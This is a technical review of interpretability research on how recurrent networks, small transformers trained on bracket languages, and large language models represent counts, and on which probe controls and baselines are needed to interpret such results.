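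A disjoint split can replace the original control task as long as it separates whatever units the probe could memorise, but it can't replace a position baseline, a length baseline or a limit on what the probe can compute.

### Embeddings and untrained networks as negative controls

A probe on the embeddings, before any attention, receives only the current symbol and, if the embeddings include position vectors, its position. It should recover the count only where these inputs predict it. With position vectors, the probe is also a convenient position baseline.

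A probe on an untrained network tests how much of the score comes from the architecture, and this baseline can be high. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical-dependency task, a bilinear probe reached 79.9% on the untrained recurrent layer, compared with 89.7% on ELMo's first trained layer. For an MLP probe, the figures were 86.5% and 92.5%. Hewitt and Liang also cite Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that an untrained network nearly matched trained ones on part-of-speech tags until the probe had less training data.

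There is a specific reason to expect counts from an untrained transformer. If its initial weights are small, its attention scores are close to zero, and attention takes nearly a plain average over the prefix. Let $k_s$ be the number of times symbol $s$ has occurred and $v_s$ the vector that attention passes on for it. Leaving out position vectors, the output is approximately

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_{x_i} = \sum_s \frac{k_s}{t}\, v_s$$

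With four symbols and hundreds of coordinates, random vectors $v_s$ are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some direction $w$ has $w \cdot v_a = 1$ and $w \cdot v_s = 0$ for every other symbol. This direction reads off $k_a/t$, and at a fixed position, multiplying by the constant $t$ gives the count. Position vectors only add the same constant to every string at that position. A linear probe could therefore read counts from an untrained layer, with a small error because real attention scores aren't exactly zero.

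This makes fixed-position probes hard to interpret without an untrained baseline. Zhang and Li's embedding control can't replace that baseline, because embeddings come before the averaging. Their probe that works across positions is better evidence of learning, since a single averaging layer produces the fraction and a linear probe can't multiply it by the position to get the count.

There is little published evidence on reading counts from untrained transformers. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) comes closest. It trained recurrent networks to tell strings in a counter language from other strings, training all layers in one condition and only the classifier on top in another. Both kinds of recurrent network kept their accuracy across the test range. This suggests that a recurrent layer can be useful for such tasks without training, but deciding whether a string belongs to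 a language differs from reading its count. The same study trained one-layer transformers on two counter languages, and their average accuracy stayed near 50%.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and an untrained model as controls. Its transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly to follow a chain of pointers, and the paper classes a step as decodable if the probe's accuracy is at least 0.5 higher than the shuffled control's. A count study could use both controls, ideally with several random initialisations of the untrained model, because a single initialisation is only one random sample.

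If the probe scores about the same on the trained and untrained networks, the result is no evidence that training put the count in the trained network. The count may still be present in both networks, and the trained one may even use it.

### Compiled networks as positive controls

A positive control guards against the opposite error of missing a count that is there. Tiwari and colleagues' procedure passed such a test on their compiled network for Dyck-1.

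Passing the test on the compiled network shows that the procedure can detect a count stored in that form. Compilers usually give each program variable its own coordinates, while a trained network may spread a count over many coordinates or mix it with other information. A probe can therefore succeed on the compiled network and still miss a count in a trained one.

A positive control doesn't rule out false positives either. To test for them, the experimenter could compile a second program that computes the fraction and the position but never multiplies them. If an MLP probe recovers exact counts from this network, the probe has done the multiplication itself, and its score on a trained network can't show whether that network stores the count or only the fraction and the position.

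## Stack depth in small transformers trained on bracket strings

Researchers found counters in recurrent networks before they looked for them in transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers, so any information it keeps about the prefix has to be in those numbers.

### Counters in recurrent networks

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with memory cells. At each step it multiplies the old value of a cell by a forget gate $f_t$ and adds a new value $\tilde{c}_t$ multiplied by an input gate $i_t$:

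$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

If both gates are 1 and the new value is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell is a counter. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that an LSTM can count without limit this way. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design, can't, because its two gates are tied together. Each new value is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1, so it can't leave that range.

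Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten dimensions, to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to $n = 256$, but the GRU accepted strings with one b too many once $n$ passed 38. They found the counter without a probe, by plotting the LSTM's cells, some of which rose with the a's and fell with the b's. The counting was slightly inexact because the gates never quite reach 1. A cell might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by 0.98 for each b, and the error builds up over a long string. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to Dyck-1 and the shuffle languages.

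Plots are less useful when a network spreads a quantity over many activations. Hupkes and colleagues developed diagnostic classifiers for this case. They studied a GRU with 15 hidden units that read expressions such as `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))` and predicted their value. They hypothesized that the network might work out each bracket separately, which would give −1 after the symbol `3`, or keep a running result for the whole expression, which would give 6. They trained a linear classifier for each hypothesis on the same hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running result and 0.52 for the separate brackets.

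This comparison is more informative than a single high score because both classifiers had the same states and the same capacity. But the running result was still an imperfect description. The classifier trained to predict it did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and its predictions changed smoothly at every symbol, while the true running result stays constant for stretches and then jumps.

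Researchers had used probing classifiers on models trained on formal languages before 2025, when Tiwari and colleagues presented their work at a workshop on world models and described it as the first to do so. Hupkes and colleagues had probed networks trained on arithmetic expressions, which are a formal language. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, studied more standard formal languages. They trained about 500 recurrent networks on regular languages, which a machine with finite memory and no counters can recognise, and then trained decoders to predict the machine's state from the network's. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones.

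The closest precedent for Tiwari and colleagues' work is *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020), which trained an LSTM on Dyck-2 and read the stack depth from its cells with a single-layer feed-forward probe. The probe was right on 100% of unseen data. Akyürek and colleagues had already probed transformers for n-gram counts in 2024, so Tiwari and colleagues' contribution is limited to probing for stack depth in transformers trained on counter languages.

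### Probing transformers for stack depth

Tiwari and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 2 to 50 symbols from Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Each transformer has one layer with four attention heads, which run in parallel.

Singh used the same architecture and describes the training task in more detail. After each symbol, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every symbol in the vocabulary, and a number above 0.5 means that the symbol may come next. Training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the correct ones. After `([)`, for example, the correct output is 1 for both opening brackets and for `]`, and 0 for `)`. By the 25th pass through the training data, Singh's networks made no errors on the validation strings in any shuffle language from Shuffle-2 to Shuffle-8. So if a probe on one of these networks gets the depth wrong, it can't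 be because the network failed to learn the task.

Tiwari and colleagues trained each of their probes, from the linear one to the six-layer MLP, for ten passes with 20% dropout. The control probes, trained on randomised depths, scored close to a random baseline.

The positive control, the compiled Dyck-1 network, has only one counter, so the probes' success on it doesn't show that they can separate six counters that share 64 activations.

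Singh lists four selectivities for linear probes and credits them to Tiwari and colleagues:

| Language | Stack | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% |

The list covers one stack per language, and for Shuffle-6 it is the second stack instead of the first. Without results for the other stacks or from repeated training runs, it is hard to know how much of a difference like the one between 83.6% and 85.8% is due to chance.

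### The accuracies behind the selectivities

A selectivity combines two accuracies. To separate them, we need to know how common each depth is in the data. The strings themselves would settle this, but a simple model gives a good idea. Let every bracket type have the same number of symbols, $2n$, and let all such strings be equally likely. The share of positions at which a given counter has depth $h$, including the start of the string, is then

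$$p_h = \frac{h+1}{2n+1}\cdot\binom{2n+2}{n-h}\bigg/\binom{2n}{n}$$

The number of bracket types affects the share of each depth only by changing $n$. Brackets of other types lengthen every stretch between one type's brackets by the same amount on average. In a Shuffle-6 string of 48 symbols, each type has eight symbols, so $n = 4$. The depths 0 to 4 then have shares of 33%, 38%, 21%, 6% and 1%.

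If the control had shuffled the true depths, a linear control probe would score about the majority-class rate. Adding this rate to the selectivity should therefore give the accuracy on the true depths:

| Language | Majority-class rate, 24 symbols | Majority-class rate, 48 symbols | Selectivity | Implied accuracy, 48 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 23.6% | 17.0% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 33.3% | 23.6% | 68.7% | 92.3% |
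| Shuffle-4 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 83.6% | 116.9% |
| Shuffle-6 | 50.0% | 38.1% | 85.8% | 123.9% |

The last two accuracies are impossible. Shorter strings make the problem worse, because their depths are shallower and the majority-class rate is higher.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the model. A selectivity of 85.8% means the control's accuracy is at most 14.2%. For the majority-class rate to be that low, the counter would need at least eight depths that occur almost equally often. A counter with eight symbols never goes deeper than 4. The strings could be less evenly divided than in the model, with most of the symbols in the second bracket type, but a random generator would be unlikely to produce such strings regularly.

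The control seems more likely to have done something other than shuffle. If it drew new depths with equal probability from, say, ten classes, it would score 10% on average, and the real probe's accuracy on Shuffle-6 would be 95.8%. Singh describes the control labels only as a random perturbation of the training labels, which doesn't rule out a renaming. If the control renamed every depth, the two accuracies would add up to at most 100%, so the real probe's accuracy would lie between 85.8% and 92.9% for Shuffle-6, and between 48.8% and 74.4% for Dyck-1.

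Accuracy on any of these controls cannot be below zero, so the probes' accuracy on the true depths is at least as high as their selectivity. The probes were therefore right at least 48.8%, 68.7%, 83.6% and 85.8% of the time. These lower limits are well above the majority-class rates in the table, so the hidden states carry information about depth. It is not yet clear how much of this information goes beyond what the network needs for its own task.

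### The training task needs only a zero test

To predict which brackets may come next in Shuffle-6, the network needs only one yes-or-no fact about each of the six depths, whether it is above zero. A counter machine likewise checks only whether each of its counters is zero.

The machine still has to store the full value because it computes each new count from the old one. The same is true of a recurrent network. Take the prefixes `((` and `(((`, which both allow either bracket next. After two more closing brackets, the first has depth 0 and the second has depth 1, so the correct predictions differ. A recurrent network carries information about earlier brackets only in its internal state, so its states after the two prefixes must already differ. An LSTM that predicts Dyck-2 correctly therefore has to distinguish depths, and the perfect probe of Bhattamishra and colleagues mainly shows that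 the depth is also easy to extract.

A one-layer transformer does not need to store the stack depth in its final hidden state. At each position, it attends to the input vectors of the whole prefix and computes the answer from them again. Only the output layer uses the final hidden state, and it only needs to distinguish zero depth from nonzero depth.

A probe on states that separate only zero from nonzero can still score quite well. It answers 0 when the depth is zero and otherwise gives the most common nonzero depth. In the model strings, it would do as follows:

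| Language | Zero test only, 24 symbols | Zero test only, 48 symbols | Lower limit for the real probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 38% | 25% | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 58% | 38% | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 80% | 58% | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 90% | 71% | 85.8% |

For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2, the probes clearly read more than a zero test. For Shuffle-4, the margin is thin if the strings are short. For Shuffle-6, the lower limit falls between the two columns, so states that held only the zero test might be enough to reach it. The real accuracy could be well above the lower limit, so this isn't evidence that the exact depth is missing. But Shuffle-6 provides the weakest evidence for a readable depth, even though it has the highest selectivity in Singh's list.

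There is a natural reason why depth would survive in the final state without being needed there. The averaging construction that Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal gave for transformers yields the depth $d$ divided by the position $t$. They also found that what their trained transformers had learned correlates strongly with the construction. Two ReLU units in the feed-forward step can turn the average $x = d/t$ into a zero test:

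$$\mathrm{ReLU}(50x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(50x - 1)$$

This expression is 0 when the depth is zero. In a string of up to 50 symbols, the smallest nonzero average is 1/50, so the expression is 1 at every other depth. The output of the feed-forward step therefore shows only whether the depth is zero. But a transformer layer adds this output to the existing hidden state, so the original average stays there unless something cancels it. Training gives the network little reason to cancel it if the output layer can ignore it.

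If this is what happens, the probe finds an intermediate result of the network's computation, which is a fraction rather than a stored count. That would still be informative, because it would show how the network arrives at its zero test. Linear softmax probes and MLP probes can both turn such a fraction into an exact depth using position information, which the learned position vectors could supply. So the classifiers Tiwari and colleagues used can't distinguish a count from a fraction, but a single ridge probe across many positions, like the one Zhang and Li used, could.

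### Why selectivity rises with the number of bracket types

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to read in the larger shuffle languages because each counter changes less often. A given counter changes about every sixth token in Shuffle-6 and every token in Dyck-1.

This would make good sense for an LSTM. Its errors build up with each update, as in the cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98, so fewer updates mean a more accurate count. It is less convincing for a transformer that recomputes its answer at every position. If the transformer uses the averaging construction, its hidden state changes even when the depth doesn't. After one round bracket followed by symbols of other types, the depth stays at 1, but the average falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

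The other explanation is that depths are smaller. In a string of fixed length, a counter that changes less often counts fewer opening brackets. The effective number of classes, $1/\sum_h p_h^2$, is the number of equally common depths that would be as hard to guess by drawing at random from the frequencies. In model strings of 48 symbols, it falls from 7.8 for Dyck-1 to 5.6, 4.0 and 3.3 for the three shuffle languages. A probe with fewer depths to separate should make fewer mistakes, even if the network represents each depth no better. This effect can be strong, as in strings of 24 symbols, where the zero-test scores rise from 38% to 90% although the hidden state holds the same kind of information throughout.

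Shallower depths seem to me the better explanation, but the selectivities alone can't settle the question. The simplest test would be to report the exact-match rate separately for each true depth. If depth 2 is as easy to read in Dyck-1 as in Shuffle-6, the overall rise comes from the mixture of depths. If it is much easier to read in Shuffle-6, another factor is involved, and infrequent changes become a serious candidate.

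A new experiment could separate the two causes more directly by training a transformer only on Dyck-1 strings that never go deeper than 4. The strings would have the usual length, and each depth would be about as common as in Shuffle-6. The counter would still change at every symbol. Shallow depths are enough to explain the result if the probe's accuracy rises to the Shuffle-6 level, but not if it stays near the old Dyck-1 level.

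The low score on Dyck-1 may also be due to too little probe training. Dyck-1 strings can reach depth 25, so the probe may have up to 26 classes to learn. If the 8,000 training examples are single hidden states, ten passes in batches of 32 amount to 2,500 updates. Singh uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam seldom changes a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update. No weight could then move much more than 2.5 from its starting value. This might be enough, since only the order of the class scores matters, but training could also have ended before the probe had separated the rarer depths. Measuring the probe's accuracy on its own training examples, and after more passes, would show whether it was undertrained.

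The larger probes' scores would also help show whether the network represents depth itself or only depth divided by position. Under the averaging construction, the values for neighbouring depths at position $t$ differ by only $1/t$, so even small errors can mislead a linear probe late in a string. An MLP probe can multiply the average by the position to recover the depth. A large gain from extra probe layers on Dyck-1, concentrated at late positions, would therefore suggest that the network represents the fraction and the probe computes the depth from it.

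### Controls still to run

Tiwari and colleagues describe three controls: the randomised targets, the range of probe sizes and the compiled network. Together, these show that the procedure can find a depth and that the hidden states and depths are related. They don't address position, which matters most for Dyck-1.

In model Dyck-1 strings of 24 symbols, a probe can reach 46% accuracy by answering 1 or 2 according to whether the position is odd or even. If all strings had 24 symbols, a probe using the exact position would reach 59%. In strings of 48 symbols, the odd-or-even rule gives 34%. The real strings vary in length, and a causal network can't detect in advance where a string will end, so position helps less than the 59% suggests. Even so, the lower limit of 48.8% for the Dyck-1 probe isn't clearly above the accuracy that position alone could give. This is less of a problem for the shuffle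 languages because symbols of other types break the link between position and whether the depth is odd or even.

A baseline probe on the network's input vectors, which hold only the position and the current symbol, would show how well those two alone predict stack depth in each of the four languages.

An untrained copy of the network is an equally important control, because its nearly uniform attention should already provide something close to the signed average that the construction computes. If a probe reads depth about as well from the untrained copy, the readable depth comes from the architecture, and "emergent" is the wrong word for it. The compiled network can't replace this control, because its weights were designed to implement an algorithm.

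Shared prefixes could inflate the Dyck-1 score too, and splitting the data so that no prefix appears in both the training and test sets would prevent this. Testing on longer strings would show whether the probe has learned a rule that holds outside its training range, but a network with learned position vectors that was trained on at most 50 symbols has no trained vector for position 51. The experimenter could instead train the network on the full range of positions and fit the probe only on the early ones.

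Of these controls, the position baseline and the untrained network could change the interpretation most, and both need only the existing strings and a few more probes. Neither would show whether the output layer relies on stack depth. Tiwari and colleagues make no claim about this, but Singh and Sharma and colleagues examined it by removing directions from the hidden states.

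## Counts read from large language models, including when their answers are wrong

The small bracket transformers learned their task almost perfectly, so their output rarely differed from a probe's reading. Large language models often miscount, but a probe on their hidden states may still recover the right number. Several researchers conclude that such a model represents the count but fails to output it, which would place the error in the last steps of the computation rather than in the counting. That conclusion depends on what the probe decodes and how accurately it does so on the prompts that the model gets wrong.

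### A count that the model acts on

Old emails and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. In October 2025, Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model isn't given the lengths of tokens, so it has to learn them and keep a running total for the current line. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

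A linear regression on the hidden states after layer 1 predicts the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985, but the count lies along a curve rather than a straight line. The researchers averaged the layer-2 states for each count from 1 to 150, and six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The curve twists through these six dimensions, so neighbouring counts have similar states and distant counts have dissimilar ones.

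*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives two reasons why a straight line would work badly for the model. First, with 150 counts on one line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart under noise, or the largest counts would need very long vectors, which the network's normalisation steps would shrink again. A curve can keep neighbours apart without long vectors. Second, a curve lets the model compare the count with the width of the text line. One attention head rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the text line is nearly full. On a straight line, the same operation would only multiply the count by the width, and the product has no peak where the two almost match.

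The count is rather imprecise despite the high R². Classifiers with one class for each of the 150 counts had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding would give the exact count only about 8% of the time. Much of the R² could come from a simpler quantity, the number of tokens since the last line break. The model's attention heads start with this number multiplied by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for long and short tokens. If token lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters and the text is spread evenly over the widths, the number of tokens alone would predict the character count with an R² of about 0.94.

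The interventions are therefore more informative than the probe. In one prompt, the line stood at 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average state for 42 characters and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six-dimensional part of the state. Deleting that part across many texts did serious damage only where the next token was a line break. However, the average state for a count also includes whatever usually accompanies that count, such as the number of tokens in the line, so the effect of the edits may not come from the character count alone.

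The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and edits alone, starting with one-dimensional regressions, and report that this "turned out poorly". They did not yet know to look for line width and character count as separate quantities. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows a small line-breaking transformer through training. Removing the directions that hold the character count has no effect early in training, but does more and more harm as the curve forms.

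### How exact the readings are

Every model fails to count a list of identical items if the list is long enough. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the list length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median over their measurements of 205 models was 50 items, and the highest was 627. They also fitted ridge readouts at four depths in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and tested them only on counts left out of the fit. On lists within each model's capacity, the rounded readout at its best depth was right 69% to 96% of the time. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last.

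The models themselves scored 31% to 84% on the same prompts. In three of the six, the readout was at least 19 points better. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, so not all of it is evidence that a model represents the right count but fails to report it. The models' scores are based on whether the first token of the answer was right, in a test that used several different words and delimiters. By that measure gpt-oss-120b scores below 50%, although it usually answers correctly at the same lengths in the main test.

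Past a model's capacity, the readouts no longer give an exact count at any depth, so there is no sign that models starting to fail at these lengths still represent an exact count that they don't output. For lists up to 20% longer than the capacity, the earliest readout still rises with the true count, by 0.32 to 0.51 per extra item in five models and by 0.06 in gpt-oss-20b. In all six models, the last-layer readout falls as the list grows. No readout is exactly right on more than 11% of the lists just past capacity, which is worse than the models' own answers there.

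The states may still contain the count even when the readout falls. Dai and Fan fitted the readouts only on lists that the models could count, then extended them to longer ones. If the states follow a curve, as they do in line breaking, a straight-line readout fitted to the first part will rise more and more slowly as the curve bends away, and may eventually fall. Fitting a new probe on lists past the capacity, again with some counts left out, would show whether the states still contain the count.

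Shan, Hu and colleagues (September 2026) report another high R² with a poor count in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered up to ten short records about city scores through essays of about 10,000 tokens and asked the models for the number of records. They used ridge regression on the model's state at the end of each record to predict how many records had occurred so far. The R² was 0.910 in Qwen3-8B and 0.827 in Gemma-4-E4B. They also assigned each state to the count with the nearest average state, which gave the right count only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma. These results are roughly consistent with the R² values. In prompts with one to ten records, the number so far has a variance of 6, so the R² values correspond to typical errors of 0.7 and 1.0 records, and rounding such predictions would give the right count about 50% and 38% of the time.

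At the position where the model answers, neighbouring counts also become harder to tell apart as they grow. Shan and colleagues measured the noise in the states relative to the distance between neighbouring counts. It was about eight times as large among counts from 8 to 10 as among counts from 1 to 3, mostly because the average states move closer together. Consistent with this, the median accuracy of twelve models answering without written reasoning fell from 100% with three records to 0% with twenty, in passages of 1,000 tokens. These models seem to represent the count imprecisely, rather than representing it precisely and failing to express it.

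Datta and colleagues report a clearer gap for letters in words. They asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families questions such as how many p's there are in "apple", with answers of 1, 2 or 3 equally common. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet linear classifiers could usually recover the right number from the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy depended on where the probe read:

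| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Letters in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Letters in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Letters in the whole word | Below 80% |

Datta and colleagues take the decline as evidence that information is lost on the way to the answer. However, the first row isn't comparable with the others. The researchers balanced the training words so that each count was equally common, but a token is usually only part of a word and will most often contain a given letter once or not at all. Unless they also balanced the tokens, a probe could score well in the first row by guessing a common count. The second and third rows have the same target, so the drop between them is better evidence of loss. Even after that drop, the probes are far more accurate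 than the models' answers.

### Count, length or position

Venkatesh gives a simple example of a count that a model doesn't report. When asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8. At the layer where this wrong answer forms, a linear probe for the count has an R² of 0.997.

The probe result comes from only 13 prompts. In all of them the count equals the length of the list, so a probe that reads only the length would score just as well. Venkatesh ran each condition with ten random seeds, but the models always output their most probable token, so the repeated runs were identical and add no evidence.

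Venkatesh also compared these lists with lists of different words, for which the same model correctly answers 10. In the middle layers, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different ones. Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more cleanly for repeated words, even though it answers wrongly there. A simpler explanation is that the repeated-word lists differ from one another only in length, while lists of different words also differ in content, which adds noise to the probe's input.

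One of Venkatesh's tests suggests that the probe may well be reading the list's length instead of the count. The list contains nine apples and a banana, so the right answer is 9. All five models fail when spaces separate the words. Qwen2.5-3B, which gets ten apples right, answers 10 here, the length of the list. Qwen2.5-7B answers 8, so not every error fits this pattern. The same list could test a probe trained on repeated words, which should output about 9 if it reads the count of apples and about 10 if it reads the length.

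Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing a target item with distractors and varying the number of targets and the total length independently. They could read both from the hidden states, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99 for the count and 0.37 to 1.00 for the length. The count and length directions were usually nearly perpendicular, but this means little because two random directions in most high-dimensional spaces are too. The more informative result is that the readout fitted on lists of identical items failed on the mixed lists. A direction that encoded the number of items in general should have worked on both, so that readout probably relied on length or some other feature specific to uniform lists.

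The mixed lists are also the fairest comparison between probe and model in this study. The models answered only 10% to 48% of them correctly, although every count was far below their capacity. A readout fitted on the mixed lists was exactly right in 19% to 29% of cases. It was more accurate than three of the six models, by 3, 9 and 16 points, and less accurate than the other three. With an error of one allowed, the readout was right in 43% to 86% of cases and more accurate than four of the models. This is some evidence for a rough count that the model doesn't fully use, but not for an exact one.

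Position raises a similar difficulty in the study of long texts. For each passage, Shan and colleagues fixed ten places where a record could go and filled one or more of them in order from the first, so the third record was always in the third place. If the places fall at random through the passage, position alone predicts the number of records so far with an R² of about 0.77. The readout for Qwen3-8B explains about 61% of the variance that position does not explain, and the one for Gemma-4-E4B only about 26%.

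### Blaming the last layers

Venkatesh used the logit lens to look for what goes wrong when a model holds the right count but gives the wrong answer. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In Llama-3.2-1B, the favoured number is 12 at the start of layer 14 and 8 after that layer's MLP. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count.

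But the favoured number entering the layer is 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. The MLP may well write the 8, but the number it replaces isn't the right answer for a list of ten. The ablations lead to the same doubt. Venkatesh set the output of this MLP to zero, and in the larger Llama-3.2-3B replaced the output of a similar late MLP with its average over lists of different words. The models then answered:

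| Words in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP replaced by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the ablation never corrects a wrong answer, and it changes the only correct answer, 8 for eight words, to 7. The block affects the output, but nothing suggests that it was suppressing a correct count. The 3B model is more promising. After the replacement, its answers rise with the length of the list and are right for eight, nine and eleven words, while the intact model answers 14 for ten, eleven and twelve. Setting the same MLP to zero helps much less, so some of the improvement may come from the average that Venkatesh put in its place.

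Changing the format works better than removing the block. The 3B model correctly answers 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separate the words. None of these separators helps the 1B model, but it answers 10 for a list of ten 1s or ten 0s. So both models can produce the right number for a list of this length. However, the new format could have improved the counting itself, not only the model's ability to state the count.

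Datta and colleagues also attribute wrong answers to late layers. They used the logit lens at successive stages of the network to measure the probability of the model's final answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 points and its MLP by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5. They call the components responsible a "negative circuit" that suppresses the correct answer.

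Datta and colleagues calculated the gap only on about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so the final gap had to be positive. In earlier layers, the lens often gives little probability to any number, which keeps the gap near zero. The gap must then widen towards the end, even if the correct answer was never ahead. The evidence for suppression would be stronger if the probability of the correct answer rose and then fell, or if removing the components blamed for it restored the right counts. They also copied activations between prompts with different answers and found one last-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B that consistently worked against the right answer. They found no head that specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

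A third account, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* by the independent researcher Gabriel Garcia, places the fault in the output layer and reports the widest gap between probe and model of any of these studies. Its prompts ask about animals in a passage, and Garcia varied the count independently of the passage's length and the number of distracting animals. On counts from 1 to 9, rounding the output of a ridge probe on Qwen3-8B gave the right count 98.7% of the time. The model itself, when restricted to the nine digits, chose the right one 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled counts had an R² of −0.042. With other prompt formats and limits on answer length, the model's accuracy when writing freely ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%.

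Garcia's explanation is that the probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions that the output layer uses for digits. To test this, Garcia retrained only the output weights for the nine digits, 36,864 numbers in all. Accuracy rose to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but was 0% when it wrote freely. The retraining is a weaker test than it appears, because nine sets of weights trained to pick one of nine counts from the last hidden state are themselves a linear softmax probe. Their success confirms that the count is decodable there, which the ridge probe had already shown.

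Garcia also added a small number of trainable weights to the attention layers, and the model then answered correctly 83.1% of the time when generating text freely. This is a practical repair, but the new weights were trained on counting examples, so the result can't establish that the original model had already done the counting.

### Moving the count

Editing a hidden state avoids some of these problems because it needs no new weights. Dai and Fan edited the state at the prompt's last token along the readout direction, and the answer almost never changed, even though the edits were sizable. In one model, a shift meant to add twenty items moved the last-layer state by 57% of the distance between two real count states.

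Replacing the whole last-layer state with one from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials for each model. Shan and colleagues got 95.8% and 100% with the same kind of swap. These scores are weak evidence about counting in particular, because the output layer computes the next token from that state alone, so swapping it would transfer the answer to any question. Dai and Fan checked this by having the models copy a given number or look one up in a short list, and the answer passed through the same part of the last-layer state as in counting.

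Edits at the items themselves are more revealing. Dai and Fan took the part of the state that changes most as a list grows and, at every item from a chosen point onwards, replaced it with the version from up to eight items earlier or later. If the model read the count from these positions alone and the edit worked perfectly, the answer would move by one for each item of shift. It moved clearly in three of the six models, at layers in the middle of the network:

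| Model and layer | Change in answer per item of shift | Same-sized random shift | Edit at the last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b, layer 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-26B, layer 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 |

In the other three models, the change was at most 0.07. For lists longer than a model's capacity, the edit did almost nothing in any of the models. Even where the edit worked, the model may have been using length as a stand-in for the count. All the items are identical, so a state taken from three items later reflects both a higher count and a longer list, and a model using either one would respond in the same way.

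In a related experiment, Dai and Fan ran two lists separately and copied the states of the last eight to twelve items of one list, the donor, into the other. They then added more items and asked for the total. A model that continues from the copied states should answer with the donor's count plus the number of new items. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly this total in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. With gpt-oss-20b, they also tried donors with the same count but different amounts of text before the list, and the answer stayed the same in all eight cases. The copied states are therefore unlikely to encode absolute position, although they could still encode distance from the start of the list.

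Shan and colleagues found that a model may not need a running count. Pushing the state at the last record along the ridge direction did not reliably move the answer the intended way, though they tried this on only ten prompts per model, each with three records. The answer depended much more on a set of attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to most of the records at once. Switching these heads off changed the answer by 54.5% of the true count in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers. Such heads could estimate the total from signals that only mark the presence of each record. A probe could then read a running count at the records even if the model never uses that count to answer.

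The same models count better when they first write out their reasoning, because they list the records one by one. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest average state gives the correct number of items listed so far 98% of the time, compared with 46% for the records in the prompt without reasoning. Shan and colleagues chose 30 reasoning texts with complete, consecutively numbered lists for this comparison, so the probe may simply be reading a number the model has just written.

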